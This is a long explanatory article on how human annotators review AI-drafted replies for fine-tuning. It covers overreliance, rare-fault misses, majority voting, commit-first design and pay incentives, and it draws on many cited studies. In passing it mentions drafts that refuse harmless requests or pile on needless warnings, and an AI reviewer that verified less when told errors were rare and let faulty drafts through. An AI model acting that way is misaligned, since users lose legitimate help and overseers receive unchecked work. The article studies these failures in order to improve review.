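Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they believed an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues put the increase in under-correction at 22%, or 0.30 points, after statistical adjustment. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The researchers do report that the effects for harsh and lenient marks differed significantly when they analysed both together.

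The label may have had less effect than the suggestion itself. The suggested mark was always three points off, and teachers' marks were one and a half to two points off on average, even though they could work out the fair mark by counting. Every group saw a suggested mark, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own ideas about grading. Several wrote that they take illness or family circumstances into account. But it seems likely that many started from the suggested 5, whoever it supposedly came from, and moved only part of the way to the fair mark.

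Goulas and colleagues think teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, which makes a strict AI more credible. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest in their summary. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, but teachers in both cases rated the AI as less able than a human colleague. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given.

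If the explanation is right, annotators may be too ready to accept strict drafts, such as one that refuses a harmless request or adds three warnings to a simple answer. The landlord draft is harder to classify because it is lenient towards the tenant and harsh towards the landlord. The study shows more directly that having the evidence on the screen isn't enough. Requiring teachers to enter the number of correct answers before giving a mark might have helped, because it would have made them do the calculation.

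### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If the same happens with text, annotators will miss a larger share of faults as drafts improve and faults become rarer.

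The usual explanation separates two quantities. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of targets found) and the false alarm rate F (the share of other items wrongly reported):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

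Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 misses 11% of faulty drafts and objects to 11% of sound ones. If the criterion rises to 0.75, the reviewer misses 31% of faulty drafts and objects to 2% of sound ones. The reviewer is more reluctant to object but just as able to recognise a fault.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that people had a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to be unimportant.

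A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. If 5% of drafts are faulty, the shift in the example reduces wrong decisions from 11% to under 4% of all drafts, because the reviewer objects to fewer sound ones. The neutral criterion is better only when a missed fault does at least about eight times as much harm as a needless objection. Missing a false legal deadline could well be that harmful, but annotators won't know this unless the project tells them.

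It is uncertain whether any of this holds for text. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) had people process 300 emails in a simulated office job and varied the share that were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis, used real emails with attack rates from 1% to 20% and found no significant difference in misses, sensitivity or criterion. At 1%, each participant in *Hacking The Human* would have seen about three attacks, so results at that rate are bound to be noisy. Reviewing a long draft also differs considerably from spotting a suspicious email, and nobody appears to have tested the effect in draft review.

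The prediction also depends on feedback. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the effect was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start counting borderline items as targets, which researchers call prevalence-induced concept change. An annotator who gets no feedback and sees very few serious faults might therefore start treating harmless phrasing as a fault. Rare faults could lead to undercorrection or overcorrection, so a project would need to measure both.

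If a strict criterion is the cause, a forced wait is a doubtful remedy, because the evidence on waiting is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including making people respond more slowly. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

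Lapses of attention would be easier for a forcing step to fix. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An interruption could bring an annotator's attention back to the draft, at least until the interruption became routine.

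Annotators probably also check less carefully when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that could look up figures in company accounts at a stated cost. In the test, 30% of drafts were faulty. When the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% were, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate, and it let 22.5% of the drafts through with an error, compared with none. People may respond less to a stated rate than a model does, but a manager who tells annotators that the new drafts are excellent could still undermine the review.

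Better drafts are still worth having, though the gain is smaller if annotators miss a larger share of the faults. If the share of faulty drafts halved from 10% to 5% while the miss rate rose from 30% to 40%, the share of all drafts that passed with a fault would fall by a third, from 3% to 2%.

### Why five annotators can miss the same fault

Projects often ask several people to review the same item and follow the majority. This works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each of five annotators misses a particular fault with probability 0.3. The majority misses it when three, four or five of them do:

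10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If five annotators each miss 30% of faults independently, a majority vote cuts the miss rate to 16%. But if they all miss the same faults, the rate stays at 30%, and the project has paid for four extra reviews that catch nothing more.

Annotators who see the same draft are likely to fall in between. For example, half the faults might be easy, with a miss rate of 10%, and the other half hard, with a miss rate of 50%. Individuals would still miss 30% on average, but a majority vote of five would miss about 25%, because voting removes nearly all the easy misses but doesn't reduce the hard ones.

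When most people miss a fault, a majority vote misses it more often than one person would. Beck's participants missed 69% of the errors that depended on a definition, and a majority of five such people would miss about 82%. They missed 18% of digit slips, and a majority of five would miss about 4%. Voting could therefore leave a dataset with few slips in its text but most of its guideline errors.

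*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on labelling images of blood cells. In the first, 10% of the images showed cancerous cells. Individual students missed just over half of these on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. In the second, on a commercial labelling platform, 20% of the images were cancerous. People who got feedback on a similar mix of images and gave yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous ones. Groups of nine missed 28%, more than the roughly 17% to 27% expected if their errors had been independent. Image models trained on the group labels reproduced most of the problem, missing 24%.

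That platform ranked its annotators and paid prizes based on their results on test images with known answers. When only a fifth of the test images were cancerous, an annotator who always answered "no" would have been right 80% of the time. Making half of the test images cancerous reduced misses and increased false alarms, even though the mix of images in the real work stayed the same. Incentives can therefore make annotators less likely to report rare faults if accepting is usually the right answer on the test items.

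Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal shared misses either. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that when a label is rare, people agree most of the time just by not applying it. If 5% of drafts are faulty and two annotators accept everything, they agree on every draft and find no faults. Showing everyone the same suggestion also raises agreement, as it probably did among Schroeder's annotators.

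Having reviewers who make different mistakes should help more than having more reviewers. In Litvak's test, the best AI system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together found 93, because each caught some that the others missed. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when any one reviewer can raise an objection. A project could show some annotators the draft and others only the user's message and sources, or ask each annotator to check for a different kind of fault.

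Even reviewers who work separately may share a source of error if they ask a chatbot for help. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used a language model when asked to summarise text. That estimate is several years old and concerns writing, so it is only a rough guide to how many annotators now review drafts with AI. An annotator who asks a model similar to the one that wrote the landlord draft could easily get "60 days" again and take it as confirmation. A forcing step that requires written reasons might even encourage this, since pasting the question into a chatbot is quicker than finding the statute.

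## Asking annotators to commit before they see the draft

Annotators who all start from the same draft tend to miss the same faults, so a project may use commit-first design, in which each annotator records a judgement before seeing the draft. Recording a judgement makes annotators work out what the case requires, which gives them something to compare the draft with. If the two differ, they have a reason to look again. For example, an annotator who has noted that a user's landlord may tell a different story will probably notice if the draft doesn't allow for that.

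Committing first could also backfire if people become attached to what they wrote and defend it against a better draft. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) describes both the possible benefit and this risk. Buçinca and colleagues, whose meal experiment included a commit-first condition, expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.

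### What changes when people judge first

Yan's experiment is probably the closest to annotation, because the AI's advice was fluent text about situations open to interpretation. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. A third of the teachers worked without AI. The rest saw recommendations that GPT-4 had drafted and Yan had revised. Half of the recommendations were sound and half were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

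One group recorded a plan and a reason before seeing each recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched the experts' key.

| Outcome | Committed first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, AI misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, AI sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

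The first two differences were significant and the third was not. With misleading advice, people who committed first did about as well as those without AI. They still sometimes changed their answers after seeing the advice, moving from a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of the cases with sound advice and giving up a right answer in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice.

If committing first gains 16 points when the AI is wrong and loses 1 point when it is right, it would be worthwhile once about 6% of suggestions were wrong, compared with about 21% in the meal experiment. But the loss is uncertain, and Yan's confidence interval includes a loss of around 10 points, which would raise the break-even error rate to nearly 40%.

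The benefit was much smaller in two earlier experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their trial, and 732 people how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases, and an algorithm estimated the same risks. The researchers scored each prediction against what had happened:

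score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

| Who made the prediction | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown its prediction at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who committed first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
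| People who committed first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both experiments, people scored best when they made their own prediction on each case before seeing the algorithm's, but their advantage over people who saw the algorithm's prediction at once was only about 0.01. About 70% of the improvement over unaided people was already present in their first predictions. Green and Chen think people learned from the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases.

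Annotators might learn from drafts in the same way, which would be useful if the drafts were good. But an annotator who has read hundreds of replies that side with tenants may start to side with tenants in the judgements they record before seeing the next draft. Recording a judgement first prevents the current draft from influencing it, but earlier drafts still can.

The experiments don't show that committing first helped people catch the algorithm's errors. The algorithm outscored every group, and groups that matched its predictions more often generally did better. People who committed first also didn't rely on the algorithm more when its predictions were better.

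Fairness improved somewhat when people committed to their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. People who saw the algorithm's prediction immediately tended to raise it for Black defendants and lower it for white defendants, with a gap of 2.3 percentage points between the two groups. The gap was 0.6 points among people who committed first.

### Holding on to the first answer

Experts may be less swayed by seeing the AI's answer first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed first. For findings on which experts usually agree,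 those who committed first were more accurate where the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate where it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are only suggestive.

The radiologists' behavior after seeing the AI's assessment is more worrying for commit-first design. The eight who had committed changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. Some of this stubbornness was justified, since only about half of the AI's flags were correct. But disagreement doesn't seem to have made these radiologists look again. They often spent little time on the AI's assessment, and when they had reported something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group.

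They also found the AI useful for fewer images (17% against 36%, a difference that could be due to chance). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so committing first did not take longer overall, perhaps because people who had already finished a case only glanced at the AI's view.

An annotator can't ignore the draft the way a radiologist can ignore the AI and keep the original diagnosis, because the draft is the thing to be approved. An annotator who clings to a first judgement would probably overcorrect by rewriting sound passages to match it.

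People changed their minds more readily in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues' *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). In one experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the commit-first condition, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They switched in 44% of those cases. Their overall accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from when they saw the AI's answer immediately.

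This design does not warn people who make the same mistake as the AI, which they did on 26% of the pairs the AI got wrong. The published figures imply that on another 12% they started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. In total, they gave the AI's wrong answer on about 38% of these pairs, compared with 28% when they saw its answer at once. An annotator who wrongly remembers a 60-day deadline would likewise take the landlord draft as confirmation, so agreement between an annotator's note and the draft is not enough to establish a fact.

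The order may matter less when the AI's advice is good. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a system built on a language model. According to a summary of the trial, accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician went first, and 75% with traditional resources. These averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong, which is when committing first is meant to help.

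People may cling less to their first answers if they review them in a different way. In *(De)Noise* (2024), people who had made decisions about apartments were more likely to revise them when they reviewed them as a series of pairwise comparisons or received machine advice. The average revision was about $65,000 in the baseline condition and between $118,000 and $206,000 in the others. Larger revisions aren't always better, but a project could try showing annotators two similar disputes together so they can see whether they applied the same standard to both.

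### Labelling first at Duolingo

Some annotation projects already ask people to judge first. *WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo, labels short sentences by what they suggest about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. After the annotators chose their labels, a senior expert reviewed some of the cases where a model's label differed from theirs, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

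The project also compared the labels from its earlier routine work with the corrected ones. The annotators' labels were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But for many labels, annotators had missed roughly half of the sentences that should have had them (recall of about 0.5), and recall exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female". One sentence they missed was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model had correctly labelled as coming from a vegetarian.

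These recall figures probably exaggerate how much annotators miss in ordinary work. The team picked about twice as many sentences where the model and the original labels disagreed as sentences where they agreed. It had also refined the guidelines since the original labeling, so some apparent misses were correct under the old rules. No group saw the model's labels first, so there is no evidence from this project that annotators produce better labels when they work before seeing the model's labels than when they work after.

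The model also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mom. So the expert could use disagreements between annotator and model to find labels to check, but couldn't tell from a disagreement alone which label was right.

If annotators' notes about a conversation resemble these labels, the notes will be mostly right but leave a lot out. A draft therefore probably has a fault if it lacks something on the annotator's list, but it could still have several even if it covers the whole list.

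### Smaller commitments for a conversation

Choosing a label takes a few seconds, so annotators lose little time by doing it before they see the model's label. The direct equivalent for a conversation would be to write the whole reply before seeing the draft, but then the draft would no longer save them time. IBM's researchers tried this and found no clear benefit.

A quicker option is for the annotator to commit only to what a good reply depends on. The annotator would read the user's message and fill in four short fields before seeing the draft. The table shows these fields for the landlord example.

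| Field | What an annotator might write | What it would expose in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question first? | Yes, where is the flat? | The draft never asks |
| Stance | Sympathetic, but this is only one side | It calls the landlord's conduct illegal |
| Points to include | Landlords may be able to deduct for damage or unpaid rent | It mentions neither |
| Facts to verify | The deadline for returning the deposit | The 60 days, but only after someone looks it up |

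The first field works best here because an annotator who has just written "where is the flat?" will look for that question in the draft. The stance and the points to include both reveal the one-sidedness, in different ways. This overlap is useful because an annotator might well think of only one of them.

The false deadline is harder to catch. Before seeing the draft, the annotator can note that a deadline matters but can't look it up, because nobody knows which jurisdiction applies. Once the draft cites a statute, the annotator can open it and find that the deadline is 30 days. So the commitment identifies a fact to check, but the annotator can check it only after seeing the draft. The annotator must also be able to add facts at that stage, since a draft may contain claims that nobody would have predicted from the user's message.

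When the draft appears, the software could show the four notes beside it and ask the annotator to mark each one as met, not met, or mistaken. The last option lets people drop a bad note without changing the draft to fit it. For facts, the annotator should have to enter the figure from the source even when the draft matches the note, because of the blind spot in Kokje's experiment.

No published study appears to have tested partial commitments like these on fine-tuning drafts. The best support comes from Yan's study of trainee teachers, who committed to a plan and a reason without writing out a full answer. When the advice was misleading, those who committed first were more likely to choose the right plan (61% against 44%) and the right reason (59% against 41%). But they chose from lists, and recognising a good reason among four is easier than thinking of one.

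The drafting model should not see the notes before it writes. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports a follow-up analysis of 58 cases from Everett's trial. The AI was instructed to reason independently, but its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A drafting model that had read "deadline: 60 days" in an annotator's notes might repeat the mistake, and the annotator would then see a draft that agreed with the notes. Giving the model the notes might still produce better drafts when the notes are right, but comparing the notes with the draft would no longer be a check.

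In a conversation with several turns, the annotator has read the first reply by the time they reach the second, so any later commitment reflects the model's approach. Filling in four fields before every reply would also take too long. It probably makes more sense for annotators to commit once, after the user's first message, and again only if the user raises something new.

If the notes take 30 seconds, they take as long as the wait in the meal experiment, but they leave a record that the project can use. For example, the project could spot a general bias towards tenants by comparing many notes with their drafts.

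### Where commitments fail

Commitments are least useful when a prompt is beyond the annotator's knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about drug interactions can't list what a reply about them must contain, and a guess may do harm if the annotator then defends it against a better draft. The fields should therefore accept "I don't know", and the project should send those drafts to a specialist. Asking before the draft appears would help identify these cases, because an annotator who sees a fluent draft first may not realise how little they know about its subject.

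Committing before seeing the draft suits some tasks better than others. If a user asks for a birthday poem, an annotator might plan something funny and then receive a touching draft that is just as good. An annotator who wrote down "funny" may treat the difference as a fault and edit the draft to match. Over thousands of drafts, such edits would make the training data less varied and closer to annotators' first ideas. For open-ended requests, it would be safer to commit only to what the user asked for, such as the friend's name and a length of eight lines.

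In daily work, the notes seem most likely to fail by becoming boilerplate. After a hundred drafts, an annotator can type "be accurate, be polite, check facts" without reading the user's message, much as doctors and students may have clicked through the SLOW checklist. Such notes fit every draft, so they don't help expose problems in any particular one. Yan's participants committed only 12 times, and even the 40 judgements in Green and Chen's experiments would take perhaps an hour or two of annotation.

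A project can make boilerplate harder to write by asking for details that depend on the message, such as which of the user's claims the reply shouldn't take for granted. It can also check for boilerplate by showing a colleague an annotator's notes and several user messages, and asking which message the notes belong to. If the colleague can't tell, the notes are too general to help. Asking for commitments on only some drafts, such as those about disputes, law or health, would make annotators slower to fall into a routine and save time on the rest.

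## Balancing the effort of accepting and objecting

An annotator who fills a required field with boilerplate may be making a reasonable choice. Boilerplate takes a few seconds, looking up a statute takes minutes, and the pay is often the same. One theory of overreliance in general holds that people follow wrong suggestions when checking takes more effort than it seems worth to them. If so, a project can get annotators to check more by changing the effort or the reward.

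### Five studies with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this theory in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could spot the mistake.

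| Study | What varied | What happened to overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted route | It rose from easy to medium mazes. Highlights reduced it only on hard ones. |
| 2 | A highlighted route or a written list of turns | It was lower with highlights, on medium and hard mazes. |
| 3 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | It fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall. |
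| 4 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | It was lower with the larger bonus. |
| 5 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | Not measured. People gave up more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlights than for written turns. |

Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. On easy mazes, explanations could save little effort. Following a written list of turns took so much work that people with the list relied on the AI about as much as people with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

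The fourth study also compared mazes with and without highlights. Its published estimates appear to be log-odds. If so, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the small bonus as with the large one, and about 12 times as high without highlights as with them. Making mistakes easy to see had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by fifty. The bonus for Beck's annotators may have made no difference because it was too small. A one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth less than a penny for each of ten tables.

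The theory did less well on medium mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlights to help but found that they did not. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough, but a theory that can explain a failure that way is difficult to disprove. Only 15 people saw the route that turned blue. The explanations were also unusually good because they exposed every mistake, whereas a model that has the landlord's deadline wrong will probably give reasons that support 60 days. When explanations only list the features behind a prediction, the pattern can reverse, so that they help on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

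### Effort or bias?

The more common view treats overreliance as an automatic bias that lasts until something interrupts it. The two views predict different things.

| Change to the task | If overreliance is a choice about effort | If it is an automatic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pays more | It falls | It changes little |
| Mistakes become easier to check | It falls | It changes little, or rises if an explanation inspires trust |
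| Reviewers judge before they see the suggestion | It changes only if effort or reward changes too | It falls |

The maze studies support the effort view in the first two rows. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a review of clinical decision support that also supports it. The review found that how much effort it takes to verify advice affects whether bad advice leads to errors. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention another experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more, presumably because they are easier to check.

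The third row favours the bias view, because Yan's trainee teachers followed less of the misleading advice when they committed first. The result also fits the effort view, because they had done the hard thinking before the advice appeared. The Greek teachers' marks are harder to reconcile with the effort view, because counting five answers takes little effort and the marks were still far off on average.

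Both views are probably partly right. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves describe the weighing of effort as subconscious, so people may not notice that they are choosing how much effort to make. The effort view is more useful to a project manager because it points to things the manager controls.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Overreliance can even be rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who wants to maximise their own payoff will accept an AI's answer when

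P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. The effort is then worth 1/6 of the reward, so working out the answer is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time, even if they know both figures.

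Holstein and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance with pay. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then accepted the answer or solved the task themselves. For each correct answer, one group earned 6 pence. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

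| Outcome | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |

Both bonuses made people choose to solve far more often, but many then entered the AI's suggestion. Some of these matches were honest agreement, since people who solve an easy image often reach the same answer as the AI. Others were not, and some participants openly said they chose to solve just to collect the bonus.

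The differences in accuracy were significant in the published tests, but with 60 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The changes in behaviour are large enough to be convincing. A project that paid annotators extra for "independent" reviews would probably get many more reviews that looked independent. A bonus restricted to risky drafts seems more promising, though it also led to some gaming.

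### When a check is worth the annotator's while

A small model shows how these costs combine when an annotator reviews a draft. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to annotators' behaviour. Checking is worth the annotator's while when

p × d × (L − r) > c

p is the annotator's estimate of the chance that the draft has a fault, and d is the chance that a check would find it. L is the annotator's loss if the fault gets through, r is the effort of repairing it, and c is the effort of checking. A check has a p × d chance of replacing the loss L with the repair effort r.

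Suppose an annotator thinks that one in five drafts citing a law is faulty, and that looking up the statute would reveal the fault four times in five. A second reviewer sends back some of the faults that get through, which costs the annotator an average of ten minutes of unpaid work per missed fault. Repairing a fault takes four minutes and looking up the statute takes three. The average gain from a check is

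0.2 × 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 0.96 minutes

The check takes three minutes and gains the annotator less than one, so it isn't worth doing. The table shows what happens if the project displays the statute on screen, which cuts the check to one minute, or lets the annotator flag the fault in 30 seconds for someone else to fix.

| Arrangement | Average gain | Cost of checking | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
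| Annotator finds the statute and repairs the draft | 0.96 min | 3 min | No |
| Annotator finds the statute and only flags the fault | 1.52 min | 3 min | No |
| Statute on the screen, annotator repairs the draft | 0.96 min | 1 min | Just short |
| Statute on the screen, annotator only flags the fault | 1.52 min | 1 min | Yes |

With these numbers, neither change is enough alone. Requiring annotators to repair the faults they find lowers the gain from every check, because finding a fault brings more work. If repairing a fault is worse for the annotator than missing it, the annotator is better off not looking. This fits Beck's result that participants flagged fewer figures when they had to supply a correction.

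L covers only what the annotator loses, so it includes the harm to a tenant who relies on the wrong deadline only as far as the annotator cares about it. Many annotators surely do care, but a project that never returns missed faults to them relies on their conscience alone.

The annotator's estimate of p can also drift. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) presents a theoretical model that also counts repair as part of the effort of checking. The model assumes that people learn whether an AI's answer is correct only when they verify it. An annotator who stops checking finds no more faults, may conclude that the drafts are good, and then has even less reason to check.

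To offset the repair duty, a project can require some work for acceptance too. If accepting a draft costs a, the condition becomes

p × d × (L + a − r) > c

If accepting a draft requires a task that takes as long as the repair, the repair no longer makes objecting slower than accepting. In the example, the gain would rise to 1.6 minutes, which is still less than the three minutes the search takes. A better task is one the annotator can complete only by checking, such as entering the deadline from the statute to unlock the accept button, because skipping the check then no longer saves time.

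Requiring a check before acceptance makes annotators do extra work on sound drafts as well as faulty ones. If only acceptance required much work, that would also encourage people to change a comma and submit the draft as an edit. The simplest fix is to require the same check for accepting and editing, and only for drafts with something worth checking.

### Delays and checklists

Annotators would use any of these devices hundreds of times. No published study seems to have followed annotators for that long, so how repetition changes each device's effect is mostly a guess. The closest evidence is a study of suggested labels, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021). One group of annotators accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and another accepted 68% and then 69%. The study concludes that annotators remained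 critical, but the stable rates could also mean they were inattentive in both rounds. These annotators also had no forcing step to get used to.

A forced delay locks the accept button for, say, 30 seconds. Its best support comes from the meal experiment, where a wait reduced overreliance about as much as the other forcing steps. On the effort view, this may be because people give up nothing by thinking during time they can't use for anything else.

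A forced delay helps only with checks that fit into it, and finding a statute probably doesn't. *VArify* (2026) points out, for AI answers in food science, that forcing steps encourage reflection without showing where the fault is. An annotator can also spend the delay working on the next draft in another tab. After a few days this may become the normal way of working, and the delay would then have no effect.

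A checklist can reduce the effort of checking by listing what to look for, but neither the SLOW trial nor IBM's export checklist gives good evidence that checklists make people think. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can "become ceremonial" or strengthen a user's attachment to a mistaken view, though it doesn't test either claim.

Ticking a box takes a second whether or not the annotator has done the check, so it barely changes the balance between accepting and objecting. With practice, people can tick every box without reading the labels. Shuffling the boxes would slow them down but wouldn't make them look at the draft. A better checklist would require short answers that differ from draft to draft, such as the name of the jurisdiction, and would show only the items that apply.

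### Written reasons

Asking annotators to write a reason for accepting a draft adds some effort to what is otherwise the easier choice. Ghosh and colleagues list giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among methods that reduced overreliance in earlier research, but no published experiment appears to have tested this with people reviewing drafts for fine-tuning.

For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset of comments and edits, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to write 2 to 10 sentences on every reply, starting with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The same requirement applied to praise and criticism, which is the right balance in principle. But in a published example about destination weddings, the annotator who found the reply perfect wrote that it explained the topic, gave several details and was clear, a comment that would fit almost any competent reply. Another annotator,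 who found the same reply "mostly helpful", identified a bullet point that was too generic to keep.

An annotator can justify accepting a draft by summarising it, which requires reading the draft but not checking it. Repetition probably makes this worse, as annotators settle on a few sentences that always pass. The habit can also carry over to a model. When Wang and colleagues trained one on the comments, much of its feedback described a reply's quality without suggesting any improvement. They estimated that about two in ten of its comments were useful for editing.

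A narrower question, such as "Which sentence would do the most harm if it were wrong, and what supports it?", would be harder to answer with boilerplate than "Why is this reply good?", which annotators can answer with general praise. To answer the narrower question, the annotator would look at the 60-day deadline, and a reviewer can check the answer against the source.

**Requiring a written reason for changing** a draft is more common and has the opposite effect, because objecting then takes more effort. HelpSteer3 required a summary of changes with every edit and used it mainly for record-keeping. Wang and colleagues had a language model compare the summary with each comment to find which comments the editor had acted on, and they dropped those the summary did not address.

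The required edit summary probably did little harm in HelpSteer3, because the editors' job was to improve every reply they received. Where annotators can choose between accepting and editing, requiring a summary only for edits slightly penalizes them for finding a fault. *Beemo*, the collection of edited model replies, had a similar imbalance, because editors had to supply links only when they searched online to correct a fact.

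An editor who must explain every edit can write "improved clarity and accuracy", and after enough drafts that may become the standard entry. In HelpSteer3, a model compared the editor's summary with the comments rather than the edited text, so a summary could have passed even if it described a repair the editor never made. Software can already record which words changed, so it makes more sense to ask for justification only when an edit alters a fact or a recommendation, and to ask for the same justification when the annotator leaves a risky fact unchanged.

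### Edit quotas

A minimum edit quota is meant to prevent lazy acceptance by requiring annotators to change a certain share of each draft. *Beemo* came close to this, but its guidelines only recommended a range of 20% to 40% and said it was not strict. Editors could also press "Already perfect" if they thought a reply needed no changes, or "Too bad" if they thought it needed too many, without writing anything.

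*Beemo* reports that the editors did not keep to the range and changed 70% of the text on average. Some said the range was hard to follow and that rewriting a whole section often worked better than repairing parts of it. The editors earned about $20 an hour, and lead editors checked every submission, so they had less reason than most annotators to minimise their work. The buttons were also fairly harmless, because the project discarded every reply that an editor marked as perfect. In a fine-tuning project, the same click would add the draft to the training set.

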